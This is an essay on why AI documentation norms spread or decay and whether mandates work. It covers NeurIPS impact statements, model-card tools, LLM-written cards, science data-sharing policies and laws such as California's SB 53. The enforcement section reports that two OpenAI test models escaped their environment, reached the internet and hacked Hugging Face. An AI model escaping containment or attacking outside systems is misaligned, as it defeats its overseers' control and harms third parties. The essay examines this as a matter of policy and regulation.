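In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a life cycle for norms among countries. In the first stage, emergence, committed campaigners try to persuade governments one at a time. The second stage, a cascade, begins once a critical mass of governments has agreed. Other governments then adopt the norm because their peers have and because they want to look respectable. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

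Women's suffrage followed this pattern. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, and by 1930 twenty countries had given women the vote. Another 48 or so did it in the next twenty years, many without much pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of countries have adopted a norm, and that some countries matter more than others. A ban on land mines, for example, achieves little without the countries that make them.

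The early stages of this account fit AI documentation well. Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues were campaigners in this sense, with a name for the problem and a form to fill in, and the White House and the Seoul summit gave the cause official platforms. The number of companies making pledges then grew quickly, but this was a cascade of endorsement rather than practice. When a parliament gives women the vote, they can vote at the next election, but a company that signs a pledge still has to do the work for every model. Outsiders could confirm that the sixteen companies that made the White House pledges had kept about half of them.

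Code sharing is further along because more authors now share their code as well as promise to. But the practice grew fairly steadily, without the sudden acceleration of a cascade. Authors still argue about whether they have to share code, so they haven't internalized the norm.

The life cycle model is least helpful for explaining how norms decline. Finnemore and Sikkink said that many norms never reach a tipping point, but their stages don't explain why a company would report on its models' bias or energy use for several years and then report less.

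### How a lapse becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different kind of decline in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed the joints, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings. Engineers had found such damage as early as 1981, but the shuttle kept flying.

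Vaughan called what happened the normalization of deviance. Each time, the organization went through roughly the same steps.

1. Engineers found something that the design didn't allow for, such as a scorched ring.
2. They formally recorded it as a risk.
3. They analyzed it and found reasons to think the joint would still hold.
4. Managers officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew.
5. It came back safely, which became evidence for accepting similar or slightly worse damage next time.

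According to Vaughan, the people involved were mostly following the rules as they understood them. They didn't feel they were taking wild chances, because each decision was only a small step from the one before. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but by then they had to argue against a long record of accepted damage.

Norms in AI could decay in a similar way. If a company releases a model before its safety report is ready and nothing terrible happens, the next delay may seem less serious. The decline in detail on bias and the even steeper decline in environmental reporting are consistent with this explanation.

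But Vaughan had thousands of pages of internal documents, and outsiders have almost nothing comparable from AI companies. To show normalization, they would need records in which staff noticed a missing evaluation, discussed it, judged it acceptable and later cited that judgment as a precedent. The available testimony often suggests that developers lowered their standards consciously rather than drifting without noticing. For example, developers told Reuel and colleagues that social impacts had become a lower priority.

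AI companies also get less feedback than NASA did. NASA's engineers could examine the rings after each flight, so they had real data, even if they misread it. A company that skips a bias test has no damaged part to examine. People the model treats unfairly may never find out, and the company can go on believing the test was unnecessary. In that respect, a lapse might become normal even more easily in AI than it did at NASA.

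OpenAI's documentation improved at least once, when the GPT-5.5 card explained what the company had left unclear about GPT-5.4 Pro. One improvement doesn't disprove a general decline, but if normalization were at work, we would expect the omission to have become routine.

### The NeurIPS broader impact statement

The NeurIPS broader impact requirement can be used to test all of these accounts, because the conference introduced it in 2020, enforced it for one year and then changed it. Every submission had to include a section on the work's broader impact, "including possible societal consequences—both positive and negative". According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl et al., 2021), the conference wouldn't reject a paper solely because of this section, although reviewers had to check whether it was adequate. Reviewers could separately flag a paper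 for ethical concerns, and ethics advisers looked at 13 flagged papers that had strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove a problematic dataset.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. It counted 185, or about 10%, as opting out, usually by saying that the section did not apply. Some statements were hard to classify, so the share ranges from 7% if none of them count as opting out to 11% if all of them do.

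| Main subject of the paper | Share opting out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

The median statement was 138 words long. The shortest had two words, "Not applicable", and the longest had 4,337. The longest was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which discussed misuse, fairness and energy use and won one of the conference's best paper awards. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of authors in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement and just under half had spent less than one.

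Authors also tended to emphasize benefits over harms. "Positive" and its synonyms appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, compared with 3.6 for "negative" and its synonyms. Only 37% of statements contained "limitation" or a similar word. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that counting words is a crude method, since an author can mention a medical use without calling it positive. But Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, and also found that some authors left out negative effects, mentioned them only briefly or said there were none. The most common concerns were bias (24% of statements), reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Effects on jobs and workers came up in 6%.

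In 2021 the organizers dropped the separate section, saying that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. A new checklist asked, among many other things, whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The 2020 statements had not counted toward the page limit, but from 2021 this discussion did. Authors got an extra page, which they could use for other material.

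Mulkay's account fits this episode best. The conference offered almost no reward for a thoughtful statement and little penalty for an empty one, and most authors spent an hour or two on theirs. The official instructions even supplied a justification for doing nothing, since a very theoretical paper could state that the section did not apply. Yet three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement. Those authors did more than the rules required, which is hard to explain if researchers act only on rewards. Perhaps some of them cared about the question, and others didn't want theirs to be the paper that said "Not applicable".

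The effort required explains much of the same evidence, since it is difficult to work out how a general-purpose algorithm might affect society, and there was little official guidance. The average statement was also close in length to the 191-word example the conference pointed to, so authors may have copied what seemed expected.

The threshold model explains little about 2020, because authors had to write the section whatever their colleagues did. A 90% participation rate under a requirement doesn't show how many would have written one voluntarily. The model would have become relevant in 2021, when authors regained some choice and could look at what others were doing.

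The life cycle theory has a different problem. The organizers made the norm official before campaigners had persuaded most researchers, and some researchers complained about it on social media. The norm therefore depended on the organizers' willingness to keep requiring the section. Normalization, in Vaughan's sense, happens when people lower a standard while believing that they are still upholding it. The norm was too new to have decayed this way, and the organizers publicly replaced the rule after reviewing it and asking authors about it.

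Pluralistic ignorance could have played a part if most authors valued the exercise but heard mainly from those who disliked it. In the author survey, some respondents supported the exercise and others opposed it, and some supporters said that thinking through the issues had been more valuable than the text they wrote. Nobody seems to have asked authors how they thought the rest of the field viewed the exercise.

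Ashurst and colleagues warned that the change would make it harder to monitor how authors discuss social impacts, because the discussion could now appear anywhere in a paper. Language models have since made this monitoring easier. The approach Coakley and colleagues used to find code links could also find discussions of harm in NeurIPS papers from before 2020 to the present. If authors who wrote a statement in 2020 kept discussing harms more often than similar authors who had no NeurIPS paper that year, then even a brief requirement created a habit.

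## What has changed practice

NeurIPS required authors to discuss the effects of their work on society but gave them little help. Bhat and colleagues tried helping developers who were under no requirement to document their models. Their audit had suggested that Hugging Face's promotion of model cards had little effect, and they thought prompts would work better if developers saw them while still building the model.

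### Prompts during development

Data scientists often work in a "notebook", a file that combines code, its results and written notes. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that adds a panel beside the notebook with the headings of a model card. Hovering over a heading shows an explanation of what belongs there, and users can open examples of good cards. When they export a card, DocML warns them about empty sections. They can also link a section to the code it describes, which makes the section easier to update later.

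The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had each shared at least one model. They told everyone about model cards, then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the participants. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. Participants had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card to match.

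| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Contradictions fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

One of the three listed the sensitive features the model used and discussed how the model might affect two groups of people. The other two noted that the model was trained on race and ethnicity data.

This is weak evidence that the prompts worked. If three of the 16 people would have written about ethics anyway, chance alone would have put all three in the DocML group 10% of the time. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. Counting that person in the other group makes the result two out of seven against one out of nine. DocML didn't help people find errors, though it did help them find the code that a section described.

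None of the people without DocML wrote about ethics, even though they had just heard about model cards. Telling developers about a norm may therefore do little unless something reminds them of it while they work. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that an hour in a laboratory can't show how prompts would work in an ordinary job, where people might learn to ignore them.

Developers also have to install such a tool. Google released a Model Card Toolkit in 2020, and when Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub, they found one project that used it. They suspect the toolkit attracted few users because it fills in statistics but doesn't help the author write about intentions and ethical concerns. An employer could install DocML for all its staff, but an independent developer who doesn't care about model cards has no reason to look for it.

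### Cards written by language models

Newer tools write the model card for the developer. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested one such tool, MCGenie, on 48 popular, well-documented models from Hugging Face. They removed each model's existing card, then gave a language model the remaining files, any associated paper and a template with 11 sections. The language model had to cite a source for everything it wrote and put "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain an answer.

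Two other checks were also automatic. The first measured how similar in meaning the new cards were to the old ones, and the average score was 0.9 out of 1. Because a card can closely resemble the original and still give the wrong size for a dataset, the second check used two language models to compare each section with the files and a third to resolve disagreements. It found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 had one to three faulty sections each. Together, these made up about 2% of all sections, and most of them contradicted the source they cited.

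That error rate may be too low, because one of the judges was the model that had written the cards, and nobody systematically checked the verdicts by hand. The judges could also compare a card only with the developer's own files, and a faithful card would repeat any mistake in the developer's paper.

The generated cards were better than the originals on some technical subjects but often included nothing about what users should watch out for.

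| Section | Empty in the original, out of 48 | Empty in the generated card, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer prepared the training data | 20 | 7 |
| How the developer prepared the evaluation data | 36 | 20 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 | 41 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

The original developers had recorded some of what they knew about their models only in the model card. Once the researchers removed the card, the language model had no other source for that information.

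MetaGAI, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, shows a similar weakness on a larger scale. It covers 2,541 models and datasets, each with a paper, a GitHub project and a Hugging Face page. Language models drafted and edited a reference card from all three sources, and people checked a sample. The tested models worked from the paper alone. They were scored on completeness, the share of the reference card's completed fields that they also filled in, and other language models graded their text from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. The best model scored 79% for completeness on model cards. Across all tested models, completeness was above 70% for basic model details but below 50% for ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts that a person should check.

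*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which fills gaps in a model's card using other models' cards. The software first extracts what it can from the model's paper and web page. For each field that is still empty, it finds up to ten similar models with good cards and writes an entry based on theirs. It may borrow limitations and ethical considerations, but not facts such as the developer's name. The researchers compared the results with cards that students had compiled by hand, and different judges reached different verdicts.

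| Judge | Model cards: students | Model cards: AdaQE-CG | Dataset cards: students | Dataset cards: AdaQE-CG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.29 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.33 | 4.46 | 4.31 | 4.48 |
| First group of people | 3.98 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Second group of people | 3.50 | 3.32 | 3.70 | 2.74 |

Both language models rated the generated cards higher on average, while both groups of people preferred the students' cards. A developer who relied on automatic grading could conclude that software writes better cards than people do, even though human readers would disagree.

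The main objection to generated cards is that they let developers skip the thinking that documentation was supposed to prompt. Gebru and colleagues opposed automatic datasheets for this reason, and Bhat and colleagues describe model cards as a way to make developers consider ethics while building a model. If nobody has tested a model on older users, a language model can't supply the result. A warning taken from a similar model's card may be true, but readers can't tell from it whether anyone tested this model.

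A generated card is still much more useful than a blank page to someone who wants to know the license or the training data. Finding and copying such facts takes little thought, so software could draft those sections and leave the author to write about intended uses and limitations. The author would also have to read the draft. When Toma and colleagues asked a language model only to rearrange existing cards under standard headings, it added unsupported material to the ethics section of 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of what an ethics section should contain.

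Automatically generated documentation will also make release audits harder to interpret. Many audits count headings or keywords, and software can now supply both for every model on Hugging Face with little effort. The measured gap between endorsement and practice could almost disappear even if developers ran no additional tests.

### Badges, data policies and trial results

Other sciences have tried rewards and requirements for longer than machine learning has, and researchers have measured the results.

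The journal *Psychological Science* began awarding badges in January 2014 to articles whose authors shared their data. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared the journal with four other psychology journals that had no badges. The share of *Psychological Science* articles that reported open data rose from under 3% before the badges to 39% in the first half of 2015, while the other journals' rates stayed low. Data from articles with badges were also more likely to be available, correct and complete than data that authors only said they had shared.

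The badges are unlikely to have caused all of this change. The journal introduced other reforms around the same time, and researchers who already favored openness may have started sending it more of their papers. Several of the researchers who studied the badges also worked for the Center for Open Science, which promotes them. Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) ran a randomized trial at a medical journal, *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?*, and found no noticeable effect. Patient privacy makes medical data harder to share, so badges may work only where sharing is fairly easy and colleagues already admire it.

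In March 2015 the journal *Cognition* made data sharing compulsory. Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018), in *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, found that the share of articles with statements that their data were available rose from 25% before the policy to 78% afterward. Among the datasets described as available, the share that appeared reusable rose from 22% to 62%. Multiplying the two figures for each period, the share of all articles with apparently reusable data rose from about 6% to 49%.

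The researchers then tried to recalculate the main results of 35 articles with reusable data. They succeeded fully for 22, but needed the authors' help with half of those. For the other 13, at least one number still didn't match. The policy had made it possible to find these errors, though they didn't seem to undermine any article's conclusions.

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public website within a year of finishing, and a rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials it covers. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% in total, and compliance had stopped improving by July 2018.

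The law may still have had some effect. An earlier study, *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015), found that sponsors had reported only 13.4% of trials within a year under the vaguer rules, though the two studies selected trials differently.

| Measure | Result | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badges at *Psychological Science* | Articles reporting open data | Under 3% | 39% |
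| Compulsory sharing at *Cognition* | Articles with reusable data | 6% | 49% |
| Clearer legal duty to report trials | Trials reported within a year | 13% | 41% |

US regulators could fine sponsors more than $10,000 for each day they were late in reporting a trial's results, but had never done so when DeVito and colleagues published their study. The researchers thought this was the likely reason for the poor compliance. An editor at *Cognition* had much less power but could apply the journal's policy to every paper, because authors had to address it before they could publish.

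Companies were more likely to comply with the clinical trial reporting law than universities and other non-government sponsors, and sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few. These sponsors probably had staff whose job was to file the reports. Large AI developers have such staff too, so a reporting law should work better for them than for the thousands of individuals who upload models to Hugging Face.

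### Legal duties in California, the EU and New York

California's legislature wrote in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". AGORA reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to do the following:

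- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days
- publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
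- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which stay confidential

They also must not make materially false statements about these risks or about whether they follow their framework. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue. Smaller frontier developers must publish a more basic report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

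SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law therefore doesn't require developers to report on bias, energy use or training data, where the audits found some of the largest gaps. A system card can serve as the transparency report, so companies that already published good system cards had little to change.

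According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no specific standards for the disclosures. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. They also decide, in their own frameworks, when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. Under this rule, a developer could give the same reasons for not publishing a report that OpenAI gave for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1.

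According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to a stricter earlier version cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the changes followed lobbying by the technology industry. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour, so bad publicity is probably a greater deterrent than the fine.

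The European Union's AI Act covers more developers and more subjects. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with it. Companies that sign the code agree to document details such as a model's architecture, training data and energy use. For the most powerful models, they also agree to write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they do.

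Much of this documentation goes to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model, and the public may see only a summary or nothing. A developer that disclosed a great deal to regulators could therefore score poorly in a release audit. The Act also exempts most free, openly shared models from its documentation duties unless they are among the most powerful, so those duties don't apply to the typical Hugging Face uploader.

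New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and that a new state office would oversee developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three.

| | California | European Union | New York |
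|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main readers of the documents | The public | Regulators and business customers | The public and a state office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

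### Enforcement so far

The first major test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when two models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident triggered none of the law's disclosure rules and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to reveal it. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

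State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a broader law in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener considers it a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident, and in late September he subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department is monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California laws. Bonta can also investigate under other state laws, so the subpoena isn't necessarily a step toward a penalty under SB 53. No penalty under SB 53 has been reported, including for the Midas Project's allegations that OpenAI broke its own frameworks.

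One investigation in eleven months is too little to show whether California will enforce the law. Prosecutors need time to build a case, and companies may have fixed some problems quietly after a call from the state. But clinical trial sponsors also faced large penalties on paper, and many ignored the deadline.

California must publish annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports starting in January 2027. The summaries will be anonymous, but they should at least show whether companies report anything. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims. According to the report, the state still needs to get better at evaluating models, and officials can do little checking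 until it does.

California Attorney General Bonta seems to want more powers. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he and a state senator have proposed a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks.

### OpenAI's request for stricter rules

On August 21, 2026, a month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposed changes would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other organizations' systems, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards throughout development. According to The Next Web, OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

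Critics remembered that OpenAI had opposed Wiener's 2024 bill and hadn't supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's description of its support for the law "a little funny", though he welcomed the proposal itself because many policymakers don't realize that a model can be dangerous before release. The journalist Pranav Dixit suggested a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. OpenAI also risked little by making the request, since the legislative session was almost over.

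Another suspicion is that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new rules could form a "moat" around established companies because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI had made the same point a year earlier when arguing for fewer state rules. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

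The current law weakens this objection, because most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If California kept that limit, small startups would escape the new costs and OpenAI's large rivals would bear them. OpenAI would still benefit, since it had already begun paying for extra monitoring after the hack. But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to take precautions, which Bicchieri would call a norm follower, would also ask for a rule that binds its rivals, so that it wasn't the only one paying.

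OpenAI's motives matter less than whether the rule would have helped. A duty to monitor models in training would have applied directly to the July incident, which existing law apparently didn't cover. OpenAI's sincerity would be easier to believe if it had promised to follow the proposed rules even if they didn't pass, but The Next Web reports that it hadn't said what it would do in that case.

### The argument over mandates

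People who distrust mandates expect companies to meet the letter of a rule and ignore its purpose. The employers Edelman studied did this with civil rights law, and some authors did it with conference checklists and impact statements. Because SB 53 allows a company to be fined for breaking its own framework, it also makes ambitious promises riskier and gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, though there is no evidence that the law was the reason, and the company had other reasons.

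The results from *Cognition* are the best evidence against this view. After the journal made data sharing compulsory, the share of datasets reported as available that were usable almost tripled. If the policy had only produced box-ticking, that share would have fallen as more authors said their data were available. However, a mandate is more likely to produce empty text when nobody can tell good text from bad, and a paragraph about ethics is harder to check than data. A reader can open a data file and see whether the columns have labels.

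Supporters of mandates reply that voluntary norms have had enough time to work and haven't. Years after the first model cards, a third of the models on Hugging Face still don't have one. The White House pledges were only about half kept, as far as outsiders could tell, and reporting on bias and energy has declined.

Code sharing is the main counterexample, since it spread largely without a mandate. But authors who share code may earn citations, and developers get no similar reward for reporting how much electricity a model used. Direct requests from the Transparency Index also led companies to disclose more, though many later stopped taking part. Pressure without a mandate seems to work when someone whose opinion matters to the developer keeps asking.

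This evidence favors small requirements that someone checks before a model or paper is published. Hugging Face could refuse to list a model publicly until its uploader names the base model, the training data and the intended use. Some people would enter nonsense and a few would move to another site, so the company could first try the rule on a random sample of new uploads and have readers grade the answers. Conferences could use the automatic checks researchers have already built to find dead links and empty repositories, and hold back the final version of a paper until its authors fix them.

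Governments have so far avoided giving anyone the power to hold back a frontier developer's release over poor documentation. A regulator with that power could demand better tests, but it would need enough experts to judge them quickly, and it could mistakenly delay a useful product or approve a dangerous one. California's approach costs less and relies on outsiders to notice problems after publication.

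Researchers can already test whether that approach has improved safety reports. They could check the documents for every frontier model released since 2024 for the items that SB 53 requires, including assessment results and the role of outside evaluators. If the law made a difference, reports from the companies it covers should have improved more after January 2026 than reports from developers below the revenue threshold. Researchers could also check whether reporting on bias and energy, which the law leaves out, got worse as companies moved staff to the subjects it covers.
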